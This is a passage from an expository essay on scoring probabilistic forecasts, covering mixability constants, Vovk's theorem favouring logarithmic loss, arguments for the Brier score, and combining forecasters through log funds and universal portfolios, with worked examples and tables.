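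With η = 2, Ann and Ben's exponential averages are 0.455 on a dry day and 0.116 on a rainy one. The 70% forecast now fails because its dry-day loss, 0.49, exceeds 0.455, but any forecast from 66.0% to 67.4% succeeds. With η = 3, the averages are 0.424 and 0.109. A forecast must be at most 65.1% to meet the first and at least 67.0% to meet the second, so no forecast succeeds.

We can see this geometrically by moving every point (x, y) of the curve to (e^(−ηx), e^(−ηy)). The new points lie in the unit square. A loss of 0 becomes 1 and an infinite loss becomes 0, so smaller losses lie toward the top right corner. The exponential average of two points becomes an ordinary average, which lies on the straight segment between them. A single forecast can replace the pair if the moved curve passes through that average or beyond it, toward the corner. The loss is therefore η-mixable if and only if the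 region below and to the left of the moved curve is convex, meaning it contains the whole segment between any two of its points.

Log loss with η = 1 is the borderline case. The moved point for a forecast of p is (1 − p, p), and these points form a straight line. With any larger η, the points form a curve that lies below the segment joining its ends.

The largest η that works is the mixability constant. *Mixability is Bayes Risk Curvature Relative to Log Loss* (van Erven, Reid and Williamson, 2012) explains that a combination of N forecasters can keep its regret below ln N divided by this constant, however long the record is. If the loss isn't mixable, no method can keep the regret below any fixed bound.

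### The function w

For a smooth proper loss, we can find the constant without drawing anything. The moved curve at p has a downward slope of size

((1 − p)/p) × e^(η(λ₀(p) − λ₁(p))).

As p increases, the moved point travels from right to left, and the region below the curve is convex if the curve gets no steeper along the way. The logarithm of the steepness is

ln(1 − p) − ln p + η(λ₀(p) − λ₁(p)).

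The first two terms together fall at the rate 1/(p(1 − p)). The last term rises at the rate η(λ₀′(p) − λ₁′(p)), which is ηT(p), because pT(p) and (1 − p)T(p) add up to T(p). The steepness therefore never increases if ηT(p) is at most 1/(p(1 − p)) for every p. If we define

w(p) = (1 − p)λ₀′(p) = p(1 − p)T(p),

the condition is that ηw(p) is at most 1. So a smooth proper loss is mixable if w is bounded, and its mixability constant is 1 divided by the largest value of w. (Vovk's recommendation of log loss depends on the opposite end, on whether w stays above zero.)

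Since log loss has T = 1/(p(1 − p)), w compares the number of tickets under a given loss with the number under log loss. The three standard losses give:

- **Log loss:** λ₀′(p) = 1/(1 − p), so w = 1 for every p and the constant is 1.
- **Brier loss:** λ₀′(p) = 2p, so w = 2p(1 − p). This is largest at 50%, where it is 1/2, and the constant is 2.
- **Spherical loss:** w = p(1 − p)/(p² + (1 − p)²)^(3/2). This is also largest at 50%, where it is 1/√2, and the constant is √2, or about 1.41.

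Vovk gets the same numbers by comparing how sharply the original curves bend. At 50%, the curvature is 0.71 for log loss, 1 for the spherical loss and 1.41 for the Brier loss. The mixability constant is the smallest ratio of a loss's curvature to that of log loss at the same p. Cabrera Pacheco and Williamson show this geometrically. If you double the Brier loss and shift its curve to touch the log loss curve with the same slope at any forecast you choose, the doubled curve never crosses to the origin's side of the log loss curve. If you triple the Brier loss instead, its curve does cross when the two touch at 50%.

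A loss can be proper without being mixable. Reid and Williamson list an example used in boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers. Its penalties are 2√(p/(1 − p)) if the event fails and 2√((1 − p)/p) if it happens, which gives w = 1/√(p(1 − p)). This grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, so the loss is not mixable for any positive η.

### Why the absolute loss fails

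Suppose the earlier two forecasters, who always say 0% and 100%, have equal weight. Under either outcome, one loses 0 and the other loses 1, so with η = 1 their exponential average is 0.380. But any single forecast's penalties under the two outcomes add up to 1, so one of them must be at least 0.5. Reducing η to 0.1 raises the average only to 0.488, and it stays below 0.5 for every positive η.

For the absolute loss, the moved points in the square satisfy XY = e^(−η), where X and Y are the new coordinates. This hyperbola bows toward the origin however small η is.

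### The losses compared

Every loss in this table has one increasing and one decreasing partial loss, as required. For the two improper losses, w refers to the relabelled loss.

| Loss function | Proper? | w(p) | Largest w | Mixability constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier loss | yes | 2p(1 − p) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Two-term Brier score | yes | 4p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 |
| Spherical loss | yes | p(1 − p)/(p² + (1 − p)²)^(3/2) | 0.707 | 1.41 |
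| Flood loss with T = 2(1 − p) | yes | 2p(1 − p)² | 0.296 | 3.375 |
| Brier loss, penalty tripled if the event happens | no | 18p(1 − p)/(1 + 2p)³ | 1.056 | 0.95 |
| Boosting loss | yes | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | infinite | none |
| Absolute loss | no | jumps at 50% | infinite | none |

The check for propriety comes first because the formula for w assumes that the loss is proper. The absolute loss has λ₀′ = 1, so someone who skips this check will get w = 1 − p, which is never more than 1, and wrongly conclude that the loss is mixable with a constant of 1.

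### Mistakes with scales and constants

Multiplying by the mixability constants does not put log loss and Brier loss on one scale. Suppose Ann always says 60% and it rains on 60% of days. Her average Brier loss of 0.240 becomes 0.480, which looks better than Ben's log loss of 0.60 on the same days. But her log loss is 0.673, which is worse than his. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (Chernov and Vovk, 2009) concludes that we cannot speak of a best forecaster when each one is scored by a different loss function. To compare Ann and Ben, we have to score both with the same one.

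People also use the constant for the one-term Brier score with Brier's original two-term score, although doubling a loss halves its constant. Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, prove that the constant for the original score is exactly 1, even with more than two outcomes, such as a win, draw or loss in football. With eight forecasters, the best possible regret bound for that score is therefore ln 8, or about 2.08. A constant of 2 would give a bound of 1.04, which no method can guarantee. The opposite mistake, using 1 with the one-term loss, gives a valid bound that is twice as large as necessary.

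The base of the logarithm causes a similar problem. Kalnishkan, Vovk and Vyugin, in *Loss Functions, Complexities, and the Legendre Transformation*, use base 2, which makes every log loss about 1.44 times as large as with natural logarithms. The constant is then ln 2, or about 0.693, instead of 1.

The letter w can also mislead, because Reid and Williamson, like van Erven and colleagues, use it for the weight function, called T above. Their w, which is 2 at every forecast for the Brier loss, has to be multiplied by p(1 − p) before the test applies. The weight function of log loss has no upper limit, so a reader who applied the test to it directly would wrongly conclude that log loss isn't mixable.

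## Why Vovk recommends the logarithmic loss, and the case for others

Log loss, the Brier loss and the spherical loss are all proper and mixable, so the checks so far give no reason to prefer one of them. To choose between them, Vovk asks which is the hardest to do well under. He compares each forecaster with an ideal one and proves that a forecaster who keeps up with the ideal under log loss also keeps up with it under the other two. The converse fails, and he concludes that log loss is likely to lead to better prediction algorithms.

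### The loss of an ideal forecaster

No computer program can be the best forecaster for all sequences of outcomes. Kalnishkan (2002) gives a short argument for this in *The Aggregating Algorithm and Predictive Complexity*. For any program, suppose that it rains whenever the program's forecast probability of rain is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. The program's Brier loss is then at least 0.25 every day. A second program can run the first to calculate the weather in advance, so its loss can be zero.

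The way around this is to allow more than programs. A *superloss process* is a running total L with three properties:

- L starts at 0.
- Each day there is some forecast whose loss is no more than that day's increase in L, whichever outcome occurs.
- A computer can approximate L from above. It prints lower and lower estimates that converge to L, though it may never know how close it is.

The total loss of any forecasting program is a superloss process. If the loss function is mixable, there is a smallest superloss process, in the sense that no other ever falls more than a fixed amount below it. A computer can list all the superloss processes, so we can give the i-th a weight of 1/2ⁱ and take the exponential average of their totals. Mixability guarantees that some forecast achieves this average each day. The average is never more than (i ln 2)/η above the i-th total.

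This smallest total is the *predictive complexity* of the sequence of outcomes. Vovk describes it as the loss of an ideal strategy that is allowed infinite computing time. It resembles Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a sequence, but it measures how hard the sequence is to predict. Predictive complexity does not exist for losses that aren't mixable, such as the absolute loss.

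A forecaster's *excess* is his total loss minus the predictive complexity. He is optimal for a sequence if his excess stays below some fixed number, however long the sequence runs.

Under log loss, the excess is the log capital of an ideal Skeptic, because log capital is a difference of log losses. Forecaster is optimal if this Skeptic's capital stays bounded. If the forecasts depend only on past outcomes, this happens exactly when the sequence is Martin-Löf random with respect to Forecaster's probabilities.

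### The theorem

For any computable, proper loss that is mixable at a computable rate η, Vovk proves that

excess under log loss ≥ η × (excess under the other loss) − c,

where c stays the same however long the record grows. If the excess under log loss never passes some fixed number, the excess under the other loss can't grow without limit either. A forecaster who is optimal under log loss is therefore optimal under every such loss.

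The proof turns a lead under the other loss into money. Suppose Forecaster says p, and a rival superloss process L increases by a on a dry day and by b on a rainy one.

1. Mixability makes the region below the moved curve in the unit square convex, so the whole region lies on one side of the tangent at Forecaster's point. Propriety fixes the slope of that tangent. Together they give (1 − p)e^(η(λ₀(p) − a)) + pe^(η(λ₁(p) − b)) ≤ 1.
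2. The left side is the price, at Forecaster's odds, of a bet that pays e^(η(λ₀(p) − a)) on a dry day and e^(η(λ₁(p) − b)) on a rainy one. The price is at most 1, so Skeptic can make this bet with each unit of his capital.
3. Every day then multiplies his capital by e^(η × that day's lead), where the lead is Forecaster's loss minus the increase in L. After n days he has e^(η × total lead).
4. Let L be the predictive complexity under the other loss. Skeptic's log capital is then η times Forecaster's excess under that loss. The ideal Skeptic does at least as well, apart from a constant factor, and his log capital is Forecaster's excess under log loss.

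For example, suppose Forecaster gives rain a 50% chance and a rival gives it 70%, and we score them by the Brier loss with η = 2. The rival's lead is 0.16 if it rains and −0.24 if it stays dry. The bet costs 0.998 at Forecaster's odds and pays 1.377 if it rains and 0.619 if it doesn't. A forecaster with a total Brier lead of 1.5 over another could therefore have multiplied his money by at least 20 at the other's odds. But a large capital does not imply a large Brier lead.

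Propriety matters because the theorem compares the same forecasts under two losses. If we relabelled the Brier loss so that an announced p counted as p², a forecaster who was optimal under log loss could score poorly under it.

### When the converse holds

Vovk calls a loss *fundamental* if it can replace log loss in the theorem. He proves that a smooth loss is fundamental exactly when w(p), the function that gave the mixability constant, stays above some positive number for all p. Log loss is fundamental because its w is always 1, but the Brier and spherical losses are not, because their w falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

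The condition limits how much more sharply the loss curve can bend than the log loss curve. Its curvature is 1/w times that of the log loss curve, and for the Brier loss this ratio is 2 at a forecast of 50%, about 50 at 1% and about 500 at 0.1%. In Cabrera Pacheco and Williamson's equivalent version, a loss is fundamental if, after some rescaling, the log loss curve can slide to touch the loss's curve at any point without crossing to the origin's side of it.

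Other losses besides log loss are fundamental. For example, the sum of log loss and Brier loss is fundamental because its w is 1 + 2p(1 − p), which stays between 1 and 1.5. But log loss is the only one, up to a constant multiple, for which w is the same at every p.

The Brier loss fails, for example, when every outcome is 0 and Forecaster gives the event a probability of t^(−3/4)/2 on day t, so his forecasts fall slowly towards zero. A program that always predicts 0 has no loss here, so the predictive complexity stays bounded under both losses. We only need to check whether Forecaster's total loss also stays bounded under each.

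| Day | Forecast | Total Brier loss | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.65 | 18.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.65 | 61.9 |

For a small forecast p and an outcome of 0, the Brier loss is p² and the log loss is about p. The sum of the squares converges, so the total Brier loss never reaches 0.66, but the sum of the forecasts grows without limit, and so does the total log loss. Forecaster is therefore optimal for this sequence under the Brier loss but not under the log loss. A Skeptic who bet everything on 0 each day would have about 150 times his starting capital after 100 days and 130 million times after 10,000.

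Vovk's proof of the "only if" half generalizes this construction. If the penalty for a small p behaves like pᵏ, he takes forecasts that shrink slightly faster than t^(−1/k). The total penalty then converges, while the excess log loss grows almost as fast as t^(1 − 1/k). The Brier and spherical losses have k = 2, so a forecaster can be optimal under them while his excess log loss grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of days.

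### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns infinite sequences, which Vovk treats as idealisations of long finite ones. Predictive complexity is defined only up to an additive constant, and no computer can calculate it exactly, so nobody can tell whether 200 forecasts are optimal.

The losses also agree about which forecasters are optimal if forecasts stay away from 0 and 1. Machine-learning researchers often restrict forecasts to a range from ε to 1 − ε, and Vovk shows that under this restriction the agreement holds for all smooth, computable, proper and mixable losses. In the example, a forecaster who may not go below 1% reaches that limit on day 185 and matches the best permitted forecaster from then on. The losses can still differ greatly in size. With limits of 1% and 99%, the excess log loss is between 2 and about 50 times the excess Brier loss, apart from constants.

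The theorem also does not rank two forecasters who are both imperfect. Suppose it rains on 5% of days, Ann always says 0.1% and Ben always says 15%. Ann wins under the Brier loss, with an average of 0.050 to Ben's 0.058, but Ben wins under log loss, with 0.249 to Ann's 0.346. More data would not make the two losses agree. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, say that such reversals are unavoidable and that the choice of loss should depend on the application. Among forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

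I therefore think Vovk's result is a strong reason to use log loss for long records with many forecasts near 0 or 1, but a weak reason for a hundred forecasts between 10% and 90%.

### Other universality results

Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, prove a bound that holds even for a single forecast. Suppose the true probability is r and the forecaster says p. His expected log loss then exceeds the minimum by the divergence D(r, p). Under any smooth, strictly proper loss whose two partial losses are convex (their slopes never decrease as p rises), the excess is at most a constant times D(r, p). The constant can be any number above T(½)/2, where T is the loss's weight function. For the Brier loss this gives (r − p)² ≤ D(r, p). A forecaster who makes D(r, p) small therefore does well under all these losses, which is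 useful if he doesn't know how people will judge his forecasts.

This result concerns averages under an assumed true probability, whereas Vovk's holds for each sequence without one, but Painsky and Wornell's constant is known. Their class of losses is narrower, because convex partial losses keep w from exceeding T(½)/2 and so make the loss mixable, while the spherical loss is mixable without having convex partial losses. Painsky and Wornell also note a drawback of log loss: the expected excess can shrink more slowly under it than under the others as the forecasts improve.

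They summarise several older results that use "universal" in other senses:

- Meir Feder and Neri Merhav showed that if some forecasting method approaches the best possible log loss fast enough for every source of data in a class, then there are methods that do the same for any other loss. The methods need not make the same forecasts.
- Albert No and Tsachy Weissman studied compression that loses some information. For any measure of the distortion, they found an equivalent problem under log loss with the same best schemes.
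- A third result concerns additional information about the outcome. With more than two possible outcomes, log loss is the only loss that measures the benefit of this information in such a way that processing the information cannot increase it.

None of these results shows that the forecaster with the lower log loss is the better one for every purpose.

### The case for the Brier loss

Under log loss, one mistaken forecast of 0% gives a forecaster an infinite total loss, however good the rest of his record is. Vovk acknowledges that this often happens to the best algorithms on large test sets, and that some researchers think any reasonable loss should have an upper limit. *A Probabilistic WxChallenge Proposal* (2025), on the scoring of a weather-forecasting contest, favours logarithmic scores for adding up across different weather variables, but finds infinite scores impossible to aggregate.

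MacKay replies that the infinite penalty is sometimes accurate, because a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome is bankrupt and can no longer bet. This is a fair answer if the forecaster meant 0%, but less convincing if a computer rounded 0.0004 to 0.

The usual remedy is to keep forecasts away from 0 and 1. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which scores the confidence of AI agents, limits every probability to between 0.000001 and 0.999999 before calculating log loss. The largest possible penalty is then 13.8, about as much as the total for twenty forecasts of 50%. With a limit of 0.1%, it would be 6.9. A few mistakes can decide a comparison, so the ranking may depend on a limit that someone chose for convenience. It therefore helps to fix the limit in advance or, as this paper does, to report the Brier loss as well.

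It is also important to limit the forecast rather than the penalty. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training language models to forecast events, discusses a version of log loss that replaces the probability of the actual outcome with 0.1% whenever it is lower. This loss is not proper. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.2% expects a loss of 0.0144 if he reports 0.2% and 0.0138 if he reports 0%. Anyone who believes the chance is less than about 0.27% does best by reporting 0%. If we instead change a forecast of 0% to 0.1% before scoring it, the forecaster also incurs a small loss when the event does not happen, and he gains nothing by exaggerating.

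The economist and game theorist Reinhard Selten had a different objection, that log loss is too sensitive to small probabilities. Suppose an event has a chance of one in a thousand and a forecaster says one in a million. His expected log loss is 0.0059 more than necessary. If he says 55% when the chance is 50%, it is 0.0050 more than necessary, so the two mistakes are about equally serious under log loss. Under the Brier loss, the second mistake is about 2,500 times worse than the first.

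Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, showed that four desirable properties single out the Brier loss, apart from changes of scale. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, describes one of them, which Selten called neutrality. It requires that when two theories disagree, the expected penalty for believing the first when the second is true equals the penalty for believing the second when the first is true. Suppose one theory gives an event a probability of 1% and the other gives it 50%. The Brier penalty is 0.24 either way, but the log penalty is 1.61 for forecasting 1% when the truth is 50%, and 0.64 for forecasting 50% when the truth is 1%.

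A bettor has a reason to accept this asymmetry, because the two errors produce evidence at different speeds. Against a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is 50%, Skeptic can buy tickets for 0.01 that pay off half the time, and he should multiply his capital by 20 in about two days. Against one who says 50% when the truth is 1%, he can at most double his money each day, so he needs about five days. I don't see why the evidence against two theories should have to be symmetrical, though neutrality is attractive if the aim is to measure the distance between them without favouring either.

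Whether log loss is too sensitive also depends on what people do with the forecasts. Suppose someone can pay c for protection against an event that would otherwise cost her 1. She should pay if the event's probability is above c. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses Mark Schervish's 1989 theorem that every sufficiently regular proper loss is a weighted sum of the losses from such decisions, over all values of c. The weights are the function T from the previous section, so the Brier loss weights every c equally and log loss puts more weight near 0 and 1. Under log loss, the values of c between 0.1% and 1% together get nearly three times as much weight as those between 40% and 60%, compared with about a twentieth as much under the Brier loss.

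This explains why the two losses disagree about Ann and Ben. When the true chance of rain is 5%, Ann's forecast of 0.1% misleads everyone with a c between 0.1% and 5%, and Ben's 15% misleads everyone with a c between 5% and 15%. Ben's range is wider, so he does worse under the Brier loss. Log loss puts more weight on Ann's range, so she does worse under that. An insurer who covers rare disasters should care more about Ann's mistake, while a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella may never face a decision with such a low c.

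On a small record, the Brier loss also limits the damage from a single question, which can change the gap between two forecasters' totals by at most 1. This matters when people record outcomes incorrectly. If the judges of a tournament mistakenly record Yes for one in every thousand questions whose answer is No, even a forecaster who knows the future should say 0.1% instead of 0% on such questions. Log loss would penalize him severely for ignoring the judges' mistakes, which have nothing to do with his knowledge of the world.

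The Brier loss is also easier to analyse. MacKay shows how to divide the average loss into three parts by grouping together the days with the same forecast:

average Brier loss = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency of rain. Resolution measures how far the frequencies in the groups differ from f, and reliability measures how far those frequencies differ from the forecasts. A lower reliability term is better, despite its name. For the Tokyo forecasts from 2009 to 2011, the counts give 0.196 − 0.085 + 0.006 = 0.117. The agency was good at telling wet days from dry ones, and its overcautious probabilities added only 0.006 to its average daily loss.

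But averages like this can hide strong evidence. On the same record, the correction with β = 1.5 would have multiplied Skeptic's capital by more than six billion.

### Scoring only what happened

Log loss depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This property, called locality, is a separate argument for log loss when there are more than two possible outcomes. With only two, every loss is local, because the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other.

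MacKay gives the example of a football match in which Brazil beats Ghana. One contestant had given 50% to a Brazilian win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a defeat. Another had given 55%, 45% and 0%. The second gave the actual result a higher probability and has the lower log loss, 0.60 against 0.69. But the first has the lower Brier loss (half the sum of the squared errors), 0.19 against 0.20, because that contestant spread the remaining probability more evenly. MacKay finds it rather unfair to score people on results that did not occur.

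*Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) credits José Bernardo with the theorem that, with more than two outcomes, log loss is the only proper loss of this kind, apart from changes of scale and constants that depend on the outcome. The reason is short if we assume that the loss is smooth and is the same function s for every outcome. Someone who believes the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ minimises his expected loss by reporting them only if moving a little probability from one outcome to another makes no difference. This requires

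p₁s′(p₁) = p₂s′(p₂) = p₃s′(p₃).

With three outcomes, any two probabilities that add up to less than 1 can occur together, so xs′(x) must be the same for every x. This makes s a constant times the logarithm, plus another constant. With two outcomes, the condition only links p to 1 − p, and the Brier loss also satisfies it.

Bickel examined five years of a multiple-choice exam at Stanford, in which 1,030 students gave probabilities to four answers on each of 15 questions. The log and quadratic scores ranked the students almost identically over the whole exam, with a rank correlation of 0.991, but the correlation on single questions was sometimes as low as 0.906. Bickel prefers log loss where rankings matter, and also because in many situations it gives people who dislike risk less reason to distort their probabilities.

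Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, gives more extreme cases for quantities such as temperature. The usual loss for these is the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up, over all x, the Brier loss for the event that the temperature is below x. A forecaster gets his best score when the outcome is the median of his forecast, even if he gave the median no probability. So a forecaster who expects either a cold day or a hot one, and gives mild weather no probability, can score better on a mild day than a rival who gave mild weather a high probability. Du also shows that the ranking of forecasts under such scores can change if we measure the same quantity on a different scale, such as the logarithm of the wind speed, while log loss gives the same ranking on both. He recommends always including log loss in an evaluation.

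Waghmare and Ziegel regard sensitivity to distance as an advantage of the ranked score. If the temperature is 21 degrees, a forecast concentrated between 19 and 20 was more useful than one concentrated between 34 and 35, but log loss gives them the same score if neither gave any probability to 21. The argument for locality is therefore strongest for outcomes with no natural order, such as the winner of an election with several candidates. For ordered outcomes, giving credit for near misses requires giving up locality.

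## Combining forecasts under logarithmic loss as a fund

An investor who doesn't know which of several managers is best can divide her money among them and let each one run a share. The managers who do well end up with more of the money, so their opinions count for more. Forecasters can be combined into a fund in the same way. Log loss is mixable with a constant of 1, so some combination of N forecasters has regret (its total loss minus that of the best forecaster) of at most ln N. The fund is such a combination, and a short betting argument proves the bound.

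### Building the fund

Suppose N forecasters can bet with a bookmaker who quotes a price for rain each day. His prices may be as bad as you like, because they cancel out in the end. The fund works as follows:

1. Divide a starting capital of 1 into N accounts, one for each forecaster. With equal shares, each account starts with 1/N.
2. Each day, every forecaster divides all the money in his account between rain and dry-day tickets in proportion to his probabilities, as Skeptic did.
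3. Each account keeps its own winnings, and nobody moves money between accounts.
4. The fund's capital is the sum of the accounts.

Suppose Ann forecasts rain at 90%, 80% and 70% on three days, while Ben says 50% each time. It rains on the first two days but not the third. The bookmaker always quotes 50%, so Ben gets back exactly what he stakes.

| Day | Ann's share of the money | Fund's forecast | Outcome | Ann's account afterwards | Ben's account afterwards | Fund afterwards |
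|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.700 | rain | 0.900 | 0.500 | 1.400 |
| 2 | 64.3% | 0.693 | rain | 1.440 | 0.500 | 1.940 |
| 3 | 74.2% | 0.648 | dry | 0.864 | 0.500 | 1.364 |

The fund's forecast is the fraction of its money that its members together spend on rain tickets. On day 2, Ann spends 0.72 and Ben spends 0.25, for a total of 0.97 out of the fund's 1.40, or 69.3%. A single bettor who had 1.40 and believed the chance of rain was 69.3% would spend the same amount. The fund's forecast is therefore always the average of the members' forecasts, weighted by their current shares of the money.

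We can call this arrangement the log fund. In *The Aggregating Algorithm and Laissez-Faire Investment*, Kalnishkan (2009) calls it laissez-faire investment and first describes it for people who buy shares in companies. Forecasting is a special case with two assets, one of which becomes worthless each day.

Rain multiplies Ann's account by p/r, where p is her forecast and r is the bookmaker's price. It multiplies the whole fund by P/r, where P is the fund's forecast. So her share of the money is multiplied by p/P, which does not depend on r. After the first day her share is 0.5 × 0.9/0.7, or 64.3%. This update is Bayes's rule, if we read each forecaster's share as the probability that they are the right one to believe. We can run the fund without a bookmaker by updating the shares in this way.

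The Bayesian interpretation is optional. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) uses the same Bayesian formulas without assuming anything about what produces the outcomes. The fund's guarantee holds even if every forecaster is wrong.

### The regret bound

Let s be a forecaster's starting share and ℓ his total log loss, and let R be the bookmaker's total log loss. Capital is the exponential of a difference in log losses, so the forecaster's account ends with s × e^(R − ℓ). The fund bets like a single forecaster with some total loss L, so it ends with e^(R − L). The fund is also the sum of its accounts, and R cancels:

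L = −ln(sum of s × e^(−ℓ)).

In the example, Ann's total loss is 1.532 and Ben's is 2.079. The fund's total loss is −ln(0.5 × 0.216 + 0.5 × 0.125), which is 1.769. The log losses of the fund's three daily forecasts add up to the same number.

As with Skeptic's accounts, the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so for any forecaster

L ≤ ℓ + ln(1/s).

With equal shares, the fund's regret is therefore at most ln N. This bound, which Kalnishkan calls "rather trivial", holds after every day, for any forecasts and any weather, even if the length of the record isn't known in advance. With 100 forecasters, the regret is at most 4.61, so the average per forecast is at most 0.046 after 100 forecasts and less than 0.0005 after 10,000.

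We can also find the exact regret from the shares. The fund's loss exceeds a forecaster's by the logarithm of the factor by which that forecaster's share has grown. Ann's share grew from 50% to 63.3%, a factor of 1.267, and ln 1.267 is 0.237, the difference between the fund's loss of 1.769 and Ann's loss of 1.532. Regret reaches ln N only if one forecaster ends up with practically all the money.

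Unequal starting shares make sense if you have reason to trust one forecaster more. Someone who gives Ann 80% and Ben 20% will lose at most 0.22 more than Ann, but may lose up to 1.61 more than Ben. Vovk (1999), in *Derandomizing Stochastic Prediction Strategies*, states the bound for unequal shares and allows an infinite list of forecasters, in which the first could have half the money, the next a quarter, and so on.

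Chernov (2010), in *Prediction with Expert Advice and Game-Theoretic Supermartingales*, derives the bound from defensive forecasting, in which Forecaster chooses a price at which Skeptic has nothing to gain. Each forecaster starts with 1/N and bets against the fund at the fund's odds. The fund's forecast is the price at which the tickets they buy and sell cancel out, so their combined capital stays at 1. If one forecaster's total log loss were ever more than ln N below the fund's, his capital would have grown by a factor of more than N and would exceed the combined capital of 1, which is impossible.

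No other method can guarantee a regret smaller than ln N for every group of N forecasters. Suppose there are enough days for at least N possible sequences of weather, and each forecaster predicts a different sequence with certainty. Any method of combining the forecasts assigns each sequence a probability, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each day's weather in that sequence. The probabilities of all the sequences add up to 1, so at least one of the N predicted sequences has a probability of 1/N or less. If the weather follows that sequence, the method's total log loss is at least ln N, while the forecaster who predicted it has a loss of zero.

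Suppose there are T days and N = 2ᵀ forecasters, each certain of a different sequence of outcomes. The log fund then forecasts 50% every day. Each day, half of the remaining forecasters go bankrupt and the others double their money. After three days, one forecaster in eight is left, and the fund's loss is 3 ln 2 = ln 8. When forecasters broadly agree, the fund's extra loss over the best forecaster is much smaller.

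### When a fixed blend does better

The formula for L also shows that the fund's total loss can't be smaller than the best forecaster's, because a weighted average can't be larger than the largest number in it. Koolen and de Rooij point out this limit and also that the fund's loss is within a constant of the best forecaster's.

Suppose Ann gives 90% to the actual outcome on odd days and 10% on even days, and Ben does the opposite. Each of them loses 2.408 every two days, and so does the fund. On day 1 the fund gives 50% to the actual outcome. Ann then holds 90% of the money, but she is wrong on day 2, so the fund gives only 18% to the actual outcome that day. A simple average of the two forecasts would give 50% every day and lose 1.386 every two days.

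Such an average is a fixed blend, a linear pool whose weights never change. The owner of a fixed blend moves money from the winner's account to the loser's every evening to restore the original split, while the owner of a log fund leaves the accounts alone. Investors call the first strategy rebalancing and the second buying and holding. *Online Portfolio Selection* (Li and Hoi, 2012) gives an example that goes back to Cover and Gluss in 1986. One asset is cash, and the other is a stock that doubles one day and halves the next. Neither grows in the long run, and neither does an untouched half-and-half portfolio. But an investor who restores the half-and-half split every day multiplies her money by 9/8 every two days, and has 3.25 times as much after 20 days.

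Rebalancing helps when the members do well on different days. If Ann is better than Ben nearly every day, restoring the split just returns money to Ben. But forecasters often make different mistakes. Beygelzimer, Langford and David Pennock mention an online contest, ProbabilitySports, in which the plain average of the forecasts did better than 99.7% of the participants. A log fund is not guaranteed to do as well as that average.

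### Funds spread over all blends

Nobody knows in advance which blend will be best, but a blend is itself a forecaster, so we can put blends in a fund. One manager always keeps 30% of his money with Ann and 70% with Ben, another keeps 31% with Ann, and so on for every proportion from 0 to 1. We spread the starting capital evenly over the managers. Each manager rebalances his own money every day, but no money passes between managers.

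Thomas Cover, an information theorist at Stanford, introduced this idea for stocks in 1991 and called the result a universal portfolio. Cover (1996) explains in *Universal Portfolios* that the investor divides and pools the money only on paper. In the market she makes a single investment, the average of the managers' portfolios weighted by how much money each has made. Li and Hoi compare this strategy to a fund of funds.

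When the universal fund combines forecasts, its weight on Ann is the average of the proportions the managers put on her, weighted by each manager's money. Here are the results after 20 days on which Ann and Ben alternate in being right.

| Method | Total log loss | Capital at odds of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ann alone, or Ben alone | 24.08 | 0.00004 |
| Log fund of Ann and Ben | 24.08 | 0.00004 |
| Universal fund over all blends | 14.95 | 0.34 |
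| Fixed half-and-half blend | 13.86 | 1 |

The universal fund's regret against the best blend is 1.09 here. To find how large it can get, think of n days of blending as a collection of simpler bettors. Each simple bettor has a list that names either Ann or Ben for every day, and he bets his whole capital on that person's forecast. A manager who keeps a share b with Ann ends with exactly what all these bettors would make together, if he started each one with

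bᵏ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where k is the number of days on which the list names Ann. Averaging this over all values of b gives the universal fund's starting amount for the same list, which is 1/((n + 1)C), where C is the number of lists with k Anns. We met both quantities when Skeptic spread his money over all fixed values of q, and the first is never more than n + 1 times the second. The universal fund therefore always has at least 1/(n + 1) of what the best blend has, and its regret is at most ln(n + 1).

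In *On Universal Portfolios with Continuous Side Information*, Bhatt, Ryu and Kim (2022) use this argument to show that matching the best constant blend of stocks is no harder than predicting a sequence under log loss. Skeptic's spread of q is the special case in which Ann always says 100% and Ben always says 0%.

An even spread over blends has its largest regret when the best blend puts everything on one forecaster, because very few managers are close to that extreme. Cover and Erik Ordentlich therefore started with more money on lopsided blends, which roughly halves the worst-case regret. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025), on checking whether software protects individuals' data as promised, uses this version for two assets, with a regret of at most ½ ln(n + 1) + ln 2. The next table gives the guarantees for 1,000 days, from the general formulas in Kalnishkan's article.

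| Forecasters | Log fund against best forecaster | Universal fund against best blend, even spread | Universal fund against best blend, Cover and Ordentlich's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 13.8 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 48.4 | 24.9 |

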